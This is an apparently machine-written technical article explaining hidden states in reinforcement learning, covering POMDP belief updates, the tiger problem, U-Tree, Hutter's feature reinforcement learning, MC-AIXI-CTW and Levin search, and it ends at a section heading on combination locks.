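# Finding Hidden States in Reinforcement Learning

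## What a hidden state is and why it makes learning hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a simulated rat in a maze. At each step it receives an observation (what its sensors deliver at that moment), takes an action, and gets a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, and the goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The agent's history is the sequence of all its observations, actions and rewards so far.

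In many tasks, the current observation leaves out something that the best action depends on. A robot at a corridor corner may see exactly what it would see one floor up. A card player cannot see the other hands, and a doctor sees symptoms rather than the disease. The agent then faces a hidden state, a situation that the current observation does not reveal and that the agent can at best infer from its history. Some researchers think that hidden states cause most of the difficulty of complex tasks, and that ordinary learning methods would work well if they were given the right states.

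### When the agent sees its state

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always knows which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ for the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so a state summarizes everything in the history that is relevant to predicting what follows. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) gives as examples the board position in chess against an unchanging opponent and, in classical physics, the locations of the objects at two consecutive moments, which together determine their velocities.

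If the agent already has $T$ and $R$, it has nothing to learn. It can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. This computation is called planning, and it is fast in an MDP. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives its running time as about $K^4$ operations when the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most $K$.

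Without $T$ and $R$ the agent has to learn from experience, and here the Markov property does a lot of quiet work. Take Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

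Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent landed in, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The agent uses the entry for $s'$ as an estimate of the rewards that will follow, instead of waiting to see them. This works as long as $s'$ is the same situation every time the agent meets it. If one entry covers two different situations, it settles on a blend of their values that is right for neither, and the error spreads to every entry updated from it.

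When different situations look the same to an agent, the problem is usually called perceptual aliasing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that even an agent that knows the optimal policy cannot follow it if it cannot tell which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a minimal example. The agent must take action *a* in one state and action *b* in the next, but the two states produce the same observation. Any fixed rule from observations to actions picks the same action both times, so it always fails. An agent that chooses between *a* and *b* by coin toss at each step sometimes succeeds, and one that remembers whether it has already taken *a* can succeed every time.

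Some hidden information doesn't matter, though. In an experiment from *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability in Control Theory* (2025), a Q-learning agent crosses a two-by-two grid to a goal while avoiding traps. It sees its position but not a second variable, the "mode". When the mode didn't affect which action was best, the agent reached an average return of 9.79, close to optimal. When it did, the average fell to 7.06. An agent's states therefore only need to distinguish between situations that call for different actions, which takes much less than a full description of the world.

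Hidden states can also disrupt learning, even when they barely limit what the agent could do. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives an exact analysis of a small control problem in which the agent sees and steers one quantity while a second, unseen quantity keeps pushing it. The best rule that uses only the visible quantity has a control cost just 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. A standard actor-critic learner, in which a "critic" estimates values and an "actor" uses them to adjust the policy, does not find that rule. Its average update settles at a policy 35% worse. The critic has no term for the unseen push, so it accounts for the unexplained movement by estimating a value function that curves far too sharply, with a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11. A critic that sees the full state avoids this error, and the actor stays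 at the optimum.

That last result supports the view that hidden states are to blame, but another of Gözel's results fits it less well. In the deep learning experiments, giving the agent memory of past observations did not help, but making it look further ahead before relying on its own value estimates did.

### Keeping a belief

The standard model for the harder case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has brought the agent to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never sees $s'$.

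Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent for such a problem into two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief $b$, which is a probability distribution over the possible present states, and a policy maps that belief to an action. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, the estimator computes a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The formula is Bayes' rule with an extra step for movement, and it is easiest to read from the right. $b(s)$ is the old probability of being in $s$. Multiplying it by $T(s,a,s')$ and summing over every $s$ gives the probability that the agent is now in $s'$, before accounting for the new observation. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ weights this by how likely that observation would be in $s'$. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

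Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how an agent updates its belief with a row of four cells, of which the third is the goal. The other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. Its belief in cells 1 to 4 becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it had started in cell 2, it would probably be at the goal by now, so it most likely started in cell 1 and is now in cell 2, or started in cell 4 and is still there. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.736. The agent now has a fairly good idea of where it is, even though the three cells look identical.

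Once the agent has the correct belief, it can learn nothing more about the present state from its history. The belief is therefore a Markov state, and every POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, even with only two hidden states.

### The tiger problem

The best-known example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two hidden states. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It receives a reward of +10 for opening the prize door and -100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

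At the start the belief is 0.5 for each side, and opening either door has an expected reward of (10 - 100)/2 = -45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the movement step leaves the belief unchanged. The weights are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right, and dividing by their total of 0.5 gives a belief of 0.85 in left. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 - 0.15 × 100 = -6.5, which is still negative because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for avoiding it.

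If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left a second time, the weights are 0.85² = 0.7225 for the left and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the right. The belief that the tiger is on the left rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two hearings cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

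| Lead of one side | Belief that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | -45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | -6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

In the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed, the agent listens until one side leads by two, then opens the other door. Waiting for a lead of three makes each opening safer but takes longer. Including the penalty for listening, the average reward per step is about 1.08 with a lead of two and about 0.98 with a lead of three.

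An agent that acts only on its latest observation cannot follow this policy. When it hears a sound from the left, it cannot tell whether another sound from the left came before, so it doesn't know whether to open the door or keep listening. If it opens a door, it does so on the evidence of a single sound, which earns -6.5 on average at best. Its best option is to listen forever and lose 1 per step. Randomising does not help here, although it did in the example with actions *a* and *b*.

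The amount of memory the agent needs also depends on the sensor. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the best policy was to wait for a lead of five. They add that there is no known formula for using the size of a problem to bound the memory its optimal policy needs.

### Two states and millions of histories

The tiger problem has two states however long it runs, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, which researchers call the curse of history. An agent that only listens can hear $2^{20}$ different sequences in 20 steps, which is over a million. If it can also open doors, it has three actions with two possible observations each, so ten steps allow $6^{10}$ histories, about 60 million.

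The most obvious fix for aliasing is to let the agent treat its entire history as its state. Hutter remarks that this is always sufficient but not very useful. Learning methods like Q-learning need to return to the same state many times, and an agent whose states are full histories hardly ever returns to any of them. The belief avoids this problem. In the tiger problem, it reduces millions of histories to how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. But the agent can compute the belief only because it already has the model. It knows that there are two states, that listening doesn't move the tiger, and that the sounds are 85% reliable.

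Baisero's lecture slides, *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, show what the same problem looks like without that knowledge. The agent takes action 3 and gets -100 and observation 1. It takes action 1 twice and gets -1 and observation 2 both times. It takes action 2 and gets +10 and observation 1, then takes action 2 again and gets -100. Nothing in this record indicates a tiger, or a variable with two values that resets after some actions and stays the same after others.

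### Discovering states and estimating them

The two versions of the tiger problem involve different tasks, state estimation and state discovery. State estimation means working out which of the known possible states is the current one, while state discovery means working out what the possible states are, or which distinctions the state has to include. Bayes' rule handles estimation when $S$, $T$ and $O$ are given, but it doesn't help choose $S$. Kaelbling and colleagues don't address how to acquire a model, except to sketch two approaches at the end of their paper. An agent could first learn a POMDP and then plan in it, or it could learn the model and the policy together, so that it only draws distinctions that affect its actions.

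Both kinds of work can be seen as a search over many candidates in parallel, but "in parallel" means something different in each. In estimation, the candidates are single states, and the belief update adjusts all of them with the same observation, as it did for the four cells in the corridor. When there are too many states to list, a program can use a particle filter, which keeps a sample of guesses, moves each one forward according to the model, and drops or down-weights the ones that fit the observations badly. Each guess takes little memory, so a program can easily hold thousands of them.

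In discovery, each candidate is a scheme for sorting histories into states. Hutter formalises it as a map that sends two histories to the same state if they are not worth telling apart. The number of possible maps grows very quickly. In the tiger problem, two hearings can produce four sequences of sounds, and there are 15 ways to group them. Three hearings give 8 sequences and 4,140 groupings, and four give 16 sequences and more than ten billion groupings. No program can track all of these at once for long, so a practical method has to work with a few candidates or build one up gradually. Hutter proposes scoring the maps and searching for one with a good score.

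Which map is good also depends on the task. In Hutter's example, tiny differences in a camera image are irrelevant to someone driving a car but matter a lot to someone buying a painting who wants to know if it is an original.

An agent that assumes nothing about its environment must allow for a number of underlying states that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, according to Shelton (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning with Partially Known World Dynamics*. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, without structural assumptions, the amount of experience required scales with an exponentially large space of beliefs. In practice, deep reinforcement learning mostly avoids listing states. Exact beliefs require too much computation, so current methods train a network to compress the history into a vector and choose actions from it, as *State Trace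 Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Experiments are needed to tell whether the vector holds the right distinctions.

### The claim that finding the states is the hard part

Hutter writes that reinforcement learning is well developed for small MDPs, but that extracting the right states from raw observations "is an art that involves significant effort by designers". On this view, when a learning program succeeds, a person has often already done the hardest part by deciding what the program's state should contain. Automating that step would make the existing algorithms usable on a far wider range of problems. Shelton similarly observes that the field's most common simplifying assumption is that the learner sees the full state, although most practical problems have hidden state that is essential to them.

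Hutter's claim is more modest than it may sound. He also says that learning from rewards is much harder than ordinary machine learning, largely because of exploration and credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Both problems remain even when the agent has the right states.

Even after discovery is finished and the agent has the complete POMDP, with every state and every probability, computing the best policy is PSPACE-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory and no limit on time, and its hardest members are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. For an MDP, the same task takes polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even an agent with unlimited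 preparation would most likely be unable to pick its optimal actions efficiently during the task. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite proofs that approximating the best policy to within a fixed error is also PSPACE-hard, and that even finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard.

Part of the reason is that in a POMDP an action can be worth taking purely for what the agent learns from it. In Baisero's example, one exit is good, another is bad, and only a priest elsewhere knows which is which. An agent that could see everything would walk straight out, but this one has to turn back, consult the priest, remember the answer and then leave. There are two hidden possibilities, and estimating which one holds is trivial after the visit. But the detour reduces reward at first and its benefit comes only much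 later, and Baisero calls the strategy "deviously hard to discover". On his slide, he rejects the suggestion that acting under partial observability might be all about state estimation.

How much this weakens the claim depends on what "knowing the states" means. If it means having the list of hidden states and their probabilities, the claim is false in general, because a planner in a POMDP has all of that and still faces a PSPACE-hard problem. Hutter means something stronger. His state is a function of the history that the agent can compute at every step, so an agent that has it faces an MDP, where planning is computationally easy. The claim is much more plausible on this reading, but it assumes that a small summary of the history exists. The tiger problem has one, a lead that runs from two on the left to two on the right. But Golowich and colleagues show, under a standard assumption in complexity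 theory, that some POMDPs have no reasonably short description of even a near-optimal policy. A small, easily computed summary would provide one, so no such summary exists for those problems.

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases are unusual. Moitra notes in *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?* that the observations in the hard instances carry no information about the state. Golowich and colleagues therefore assume that observations are at least somewhat informative, meaning that clearly different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different predictions about what the agent will observe. A sensor that gives the true state half the time and a random one otherwise meets this assumption. Old observations then quickly stop mattering, so a planner can use a short window of recent ones to find a near-optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent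 in the running time grows only like a logarithm of the problem's size.

Dobson and colleagues get a similar running time from a weaker condition. They require only that the agent can guess the state from the current observation alone and be right with some fixed probability, whatever the state is. If that probability is one half, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is below one in a thousand, so at least one of the agent's last ten guesses was almost certainly right. The agent does not know which one, but it can keep track of the possibilities, which takes far less memory than the full history. Planning is still harder than in an MDP, even with such helpful observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method exists if a widely used conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic puzzles is true.

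## Searching over summaries of the past: U-Tree and feature reinforcement learning

The simplest rule for turning a history into a state is to keep only the last few observations. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (1995), explains why this often works badly. A window that is too long multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about, while one that is too short makes different situations look alike. Most tasks also need more memory at some steps than at others, so no single length suits the whole task. McCallum, and later Hutter, wrote programs that search for a better rule by generating candidate maps from histories to states, comparing them on the agent's experience, and keeping the ones that do well.

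### U-Tree

McCallum's Nearest Sequence Memory stored every step of raw experience and had no explicit map. To choose an action, it searched for earlier moments whose preceding actions, observations and rewards matched the latest ones for the longest stretch, then averaged the values recorded there. On a simulated spaceship-docking task with unreliable sensors, it learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, while an earlier method took almost 8,000. The policy was not quite optimal, which McCallum attributed mainly to noise. When similar histories led to different rewards, the program could not distinguish chance from a real difference in the situation.

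U-Tree adds a statistical test for that. *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes it as a program that builds a tree of questions about the recent past. Each question is about either an action or one feature of an observation, a certain number of steps back. The agent starts at the root and follows the answers down to a leaf, which is its state. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action.

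The tree starts as a single leaf, so at first the agent treats every situation as the same. The program grows a "fringe" of provisional branches beneath each leaf and sorts its stored experience into them. It then compares the future rewards in different branches using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap is too large to be chance, the provisional branches become real leaves and a new fringe grows below them. Because the program stores raw experience, it can re-sort old steps every time it adds a distinction.

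The fringe can be more than one level deep, which helps when a question is useful only in combination with another. Suppose the reward is high only if the last two coin flips matched. Knowing one flip doesn't help the agent predict the reward, so U-Tree would need a two-level fringe to find a useful split.

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent steers among slower and faster trucks but cannot control its speed. It has five actions: look ahead in the left, centre or right lane, look backward, or move into the lane it is looking at. It receives a reward of -10 for scraping a slower truck, -1 whenever a faster truck is honking behind it, and +0.1 for a step of clear progress. Since it looks in only one direction at a time, it has to remember what it saw elsewhere.

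The simulated world has over 21,000 states, and the sensors can produce over 2,500 different observations. Some situations require a memory of three steps, and a fixed window of that length would give $2500^3$ states, more than 15 billion. U-Tree solved the task with 143 states. The policy it learned also drove better than one that an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

Two hours is not a demanding standard, and the sensors made the task easier by reporting whether the agent was looking at a truck, how far away the truck was and whether it was getting closer. U-Tree selected from features that McCallum had chosen, which is much easier than finding them in camera images.

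### Scoring a whole map by code length

U-Tree scores each split separately, but Hutter wanted one number for a whole map, so that any search method could compare any two maps. His score is a code length, the number of bits needed to write down, in terms of the map's states, what happened to the agent. It comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together.

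To write down $n$ symbols of $m$ kinds, the code needs about

$$\mathrm{CL} = n\,H + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits. $H$ is the entropy of the symbols' frequencies, which is 0 if every symbol is the same and 1 for a fair coin. The other term is the price of writing down the frequencies. Since $n$ samples only pin down a frequency to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, half of $\log_2 n$ bits is precise enough for each. The score of a map $\Phi$ on a history $h$ is then

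$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi \mid h) = \mathrm{CL}(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + \mathrm{CL}(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + \mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$$

and lower is better. The last term penalises complicated maps, and Hutter allows dropping it when all the candidates are fairly simple.

Only the rewards matter to the agent, but the score must also include the states. If a map puts everything into one state, the states take no bits to encode, but the rewards look random and take many. If it uses the full history as the state, no state repeats and there are no frequencies to learn from. The score leaves out the observations themselves, so a robot with a camera doesn't have to predict every pixel, only what helps predict its rewards.

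Hutter works through an example with one action. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the present one. To keep the example small, he requires the reward to be predictable from the current state alone. The candidate summaries are trees that keep the last $k$ observations.

With depth one, the agent knows the present flip but not the previous one. After a 0 the reward is 0 or 2, and after a 1 it is 1 or 3, so each reward still costs one bit. Each new state costs another bit, since it is a coin flip. That makes two bits per step, exactly what the agent would pay for the rewards with no memory at all. With depth two, the new state still costs one bit, because half of it is already known from the state before, and the reward follows from the state for free. Hutter's formulas give these totals for 1,000 steps:

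| Depth of the tree | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The right tree wins easily. A third level predicts nothing new and only adds frequencies to write down.

But the table also shows that any search that builds the tree up gradually can get stuck. Depth one scores worse than no memory, so a search that only accepts improvements never leaves depth zero. Hutter's search sometimes accepts a worse map, with a probability that halves for every extra bit. Going from depth zero to depth one adds 21 bits, so the search would take that step about once in two million attempts.

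Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, changed the score in a way that happens to remove this trap. They weighted the state code by 0.1 and the reward code by 0.9, and cut the penalty for the frequencies to a tenth. With these changes, the four totals in Hutter's example become about 1,801, 1,003, 105 and 109. Depth two is still the best, and each added level up to that depth now lowers the total.

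### Ten searches at different temperatures

Even with a good score, there are too many trees to try them all. Nguyen and colleagues use context trees, which read the history backwards, starting with the latest observation, then the action before it, and so on. For the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, their counting formula gives 5 trees of depth two or less, 15,877 of depth four or less, and about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ of depth six or less, even though depth six covers only the last three actions and observations.

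They narrow this down by requiring that the current leaf, the next action and the next observation always determine the next leaf. For example, a tree over binary observations might have the leaves 0, 11, 001 and 101, with the latest observation written last. If the agent is in leaf 0 and observes 1, its history now ends in 01. The next leaf could be 001 or 101, and the current leaf doesn't determine which. They exclude such trees because the leaves can't serve as the states of an MDP.

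The agent begins with 5,000 random actions. The program then searches for the tree with the lowest cost on that history, using a method called parallel tempering:

1. It starts ten chains. Each chain holds one tree and has a fixed temperature, and the hottest is ten times as hot as the coldest.
2. In each chain, it proposes a new tree. It tosses a coin to decide between splitting a leaf and merging a group of leaves, then picks the place at random. If the change breaks the rule about next leaves, it splits or merges further nodes until the tree obeys the rule again.
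3. It accepts the new tree with probability $\min\{1,\; c\,e^{-(C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}})/T}\}$, where $C$ is the cost and $T$ the temperature. The factor $c$ corrects for the fact that some trees offer more possible moves than others.
4. In about 30% of rounds, it also picks two chains with neighbouring temperatures and considers swapping their trees.
5. After 100 rounds, it returns the cheapest tree it has found.

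Hot chains explore and cold chains refine. If the coldest chain would accept some bad change once in a thousand tries, the hottest would accept it about half the time (ignoring $c$). A hot chain can therefore get through a stretch of bad trees to reach a good one, but it won't stay there for long. The swaps solve this problem. For chains with costs $C_i$ and $C_{i+1}$ and temperatures $T_i < T_{i+1}$, the probability of swapping is

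$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(C_i - C_{i+1})\left(\frac{1}{T_i}-\frac{1}{T_{i+1}}\right)}\right\}$$

If the hotter chain's tree has the lower objective value, the exponent is positive and the chains always swap trees. Better trees move to colder chains, where the search refines them, and worse ones move to hotter chains, where they change more.

Nguyen and colleagues add some shortcuts. Once a split lowers the cost, the program never undoes it in that chain and copies the new states into the other chains. It also never splits a leaf that the agent hasn't visited. These rules make the chains less independent than in textbook parallel tempering, but the search has only 100 rounds. Ten chains make about a thousand proposals in total, a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

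The remaining steps are ordinary reinforcement learning. The program uses the selected tree to turn the history into a sequence of states, estimates transitions and rewards from that sequence, and computes Q-values by dynamic programming. It estimates rewards optimistically, including one imaginary maximum reward in each average so that the agent will try actions it has rarely taken. The agent then improves its Q-values by Q-learning.

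### Keeping all the trees

MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues describe in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), averages the predictions of every tree up to a fixed depth instead of choosing one. It gives simpler trees more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards trees that predict well. There are too many trees to store separately, but they overlap so much that one data structure can hold them all.

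The program encodes the history as bits and keeps a full binary tree of contexts. Each node has counts of the zeros and ones that followed its context, and from these it computes a probability $P_{kt}$ for everything seen there. It then combines the nodes from the bottom up:

$$P_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{\,0}\,P_w^{\,1}$$

Half of the weight goes to the trees that stop at this node. The other half goes to the trees that split here, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the two branches below. Multiplying this out from the root gives a weighted sum over every tree. There are 458,330 binary trees of depth five or less, but after a new bit, updating the six nodes on one path from the root to a leaf correctly revises all their weights.

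An agent can therefore track a huge number of candidate maps at once, provided that they share their parts in this way. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* proves that if the environment depends only on a fixed number of recent steps and the trees are deep enough, the mixture's average squared prediction error shrinks to zero roughly like $\log n / n$. However, the agent has no single set of states, so it cannot keep a table of Q-values and has to simulate possible futures from the mixture before every action.

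### One tree against all of them

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with MC-AIXI-CTW, U-Tree and active-LZ, a method built on the Lempel-Ziv compression scheme. They used four small tasks.

| Task | What the observation leaves out | States found | Result for the single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid with a reward in one corner | Everything, as observations carry no information | 34 | Optimal after 5,000 steps, like MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree. Active-LZ did not get there in 50,000 |
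| Tiger | Which door hides the tiger | 39 | Level with MC-AIXI-CTW from 10,000 steps. U-Tree was slower and active-LZ far worse |
| Cheese maze with 11 cells | Which of several similar cells the agent is in | 43 | Slightly behind MC-AIXI-CTW at first, level from 10,000 steps. Ahead of U-Tree and active-LZ |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | The opponent's card | 89 | Comparable to MC-AIXI-CTW. U-Tree and active-LZ lost money |

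In the cheese maze, the agent senses only which of the four sides of its cell have walls, so the eleven cells produce just six different observations. The tree first splits on the latest observation, and in most cases it needs little more. Two of the observations, a vertical and a horizontal stretch of corridor, occur in several places. For these, the tree uses its variable memory to split also on the agent's last move and what it observed before that, which identifies the corridor it is in.

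On the tiger problem, the single tree, MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree all ended up with the same suboptimal policy. The policy is to listen twice and open a door if the sounds agree, and otherwise to listen once more and go with the majority. Nguyen and colleagues call this optimal, but a two-to-one majority is a lead of only one, which is too little evidence for opening a door. As they describe it, the policy earns about 0.33 per step, against 1.08 for waiting until one side leads by two. A context tree has no counter, so it has to store the lead as separate sound sequences, which partly explains why it used 39 states and still did worse than a rule that needs five.

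The main finding is that picking one map did about as well as averaging over all of them, and took minutes instead of hours. The averages come from ten runs and have no error bars, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference, but the gaps to active-LZ were large. Nguyen and colleagues think their method beat U-Tree because it scores the whole tree, while U-Tree evaluates one split at a time. They didn't test this separately, and the two programs also differ in how they explore and learn.

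These four tasks fit the view that finding the states is the hard part, since the program needed only dynamic programming and Q-learning once it had a tree. They also make exploration very easy, because the agent receives every kind of reward many times in 5,000 random actions. If it had never found a reward, every reward in its history would be zero, and the best-scoring map would be the one with a single state. A score based on rewards can't be used to find hidden states until the agent has happened to receive the rewards that depend on them.

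### Choosing from a list

Other researchers dropped the search and asked how much reward an agent loses while finding the right map on a given list. They measure this loss, called regret, over $T$ steps against an agent that had the right map and the best policy from the start. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2011), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if at least one map on a finite list produces an MDP, an agent can keep its regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$. Ortner and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for an agent that is given the right map and has to learn only the MDP. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

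For each map, the agent calculates the highest average reward consistent with its experience so far, then uses the map with the highest value to choose its actions. If the actual rewards fall short by more than chance can explain, the map was wrong and the agent drops it. The agent never has to check directly whether a map's states are Markov, because a wrong map does no harm if the agent still earns the predicted reward.

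So selecting from a short list adds surprisingly little to the difficulty of learning. The bounds get worse as the list gets longer, and they would be useless for a list of $10^{25}$ trees. They also don't cover how to produce the list, which is the problem U-Tree and Hutter's search are meant to solve.

### Searching over programs

An agent can also search for a good policy directly, without constructing states. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) did this for mazes with hidden state in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, searching over short programs that steer the agent. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the details.

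Levin search gives more time to more probable programs. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions, so short programs tend to be more probable. In phase $P$, the search runs each program whose probability is at least $1/P$ for a number of steps proportional to its probability times $P$. This limit keeps a program caught in an endless loop from using more than its share of the time. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles $P$ and starts again.

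The maze had 952 free cells and a shortest path of 127 steps. The agent could tell only whether the cells ahead, to its left and to its right were free. Eight of its instructions had the form "walk forward until the left side is free, then turn left", with different conditions and turns. A ninth jumped back to an earlier instruction a set number of times. If the agent hit a wall, it went back to the start and the program stopped.

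After 97 million steps, Levin search found a program of four instructions. The program moves the agent to the fifth opening on the left, turns it left, and does this six times in all. A random draw of instructions would produce it about once in 3.8 million tries. The program does not represent the agent's position. Its loop counters serve as its memory, tracking how many openings the agent has passed and how many turns it has made.

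The same experiment also cleanly tests how much hidden state hurts Q-learning. When Schmidhuber and colleagues gave Q-learning the agent's exact cell, it solved the maze in about 695,000 steps on average. Given only the walls around the agent, or only the last five instructions, it never solved the maze in five runs of a billion steps each. This fits the view that ordinary methods work well once they have the right states. Levin search's success is weaker evidence for searching over programs in general, because this maze had an unusually regular solution and the instructions suited it well. Schmidhuber and colleagues say that the method fails on problems whose solutions are all complicated.

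They did find a way to shorten the search. After each success, the program raises the probabilities of the instructions it has just used, and it later undoes changes that do not lead to faster rewards. In a smaller maze with seven goals, plain Levin search took 27.8 million steps to find them all. When the program learned from each goal before moving on to the next harder one, it took about 405,000 steps.

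### Why the problems stayed small

In his 2009 paper, Hutter already called MDPs with unstructured states "clearly limited to very simple tasks". Each leaf of a tree is a separate state, so what the agent learns in one leaf doesn't help it in a similar one. With camera images, almost every history would lead to a leaf the agent had never visited.

Long memories are another problem. To use an observation from ten steps ago, a context tree that reads backwards has to branch on everything in between, which brings back the curse of history. U-Tree can skip directly to a feature several steps back, but it still has to test each feature at each delay. Mahmud (2010), in *Constructing States for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the tree with a finite automaton, which updates its state after every step and can retain a fact indefinitely. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter got a similar effect from trees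 whose branches loop back, and solved mazes in which an early cue matters much later.

Hutter had also planned to split each state into several variables, so that the agent could learn about each separately. But the program then has to work out, for every candidate map, which variables influence which, and finding the best answer is NP-complete. A simpler method, in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013), drops the code length and scores each map by the errors that Q-learning makes when it uses the map's states, plus a penalty for size. This score works with approximate value functions as well as tables. *Feature Reinforcement Learning: State of the Art*, a 2014 review by the same three authors, reports that this method beat MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with a limited view. The review says that most successes until then were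 on "toy problems" and names Atari games as the next challenge. Later work on hidden states in larger tasks has mostly trained recurrent networks instead.

The review's early Atari results count against the view that good states are all that is missing. Programs that planned ahead in a simulator played much better than programs that learned from a fixed set of screen features, and poor features were an obvious possible explanation. Daswani and colleagues trained a more flexible model on games played by a planner, using features of the same kind, and it predicted the planner's returns well. They concluded that the features might not be the problem. The result was preliminary, and they measured accuracy only on the games used for training.

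## A combination lock seen through noisy images

Hutter's score is no help until the agent has found some rewards, and in a combination lock it may never find any. For example, a lock might take 100 steps to open, with only one right action out of ten at each step. A wrong action puts the agent in a dead state for the rest of the attempt, and the reward comes only after the hundredth right action. An agent that acts at random opens this lock with probability $10^{-100}$.

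An agent that sees its state needs at most about 1,000 attempts. After each action it sees either the next stage of the lock or the dead state, so it knows at once whether the action was right. On every attempt it repeats the right actions it has already found, then tries something new at the first step it hasn't solved. Each of the 100 steps takes at most ten attempts. The agent has to keep a record of what it has tried, because if it acted at random, its chances would be as bad as before, even though it could see its state.

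Now suppose the agent sees only a noisy image of the lock, and no image appears twice. The lock hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer keep its record, because it can't tell whether it has been in a situation before.

### A harder lock

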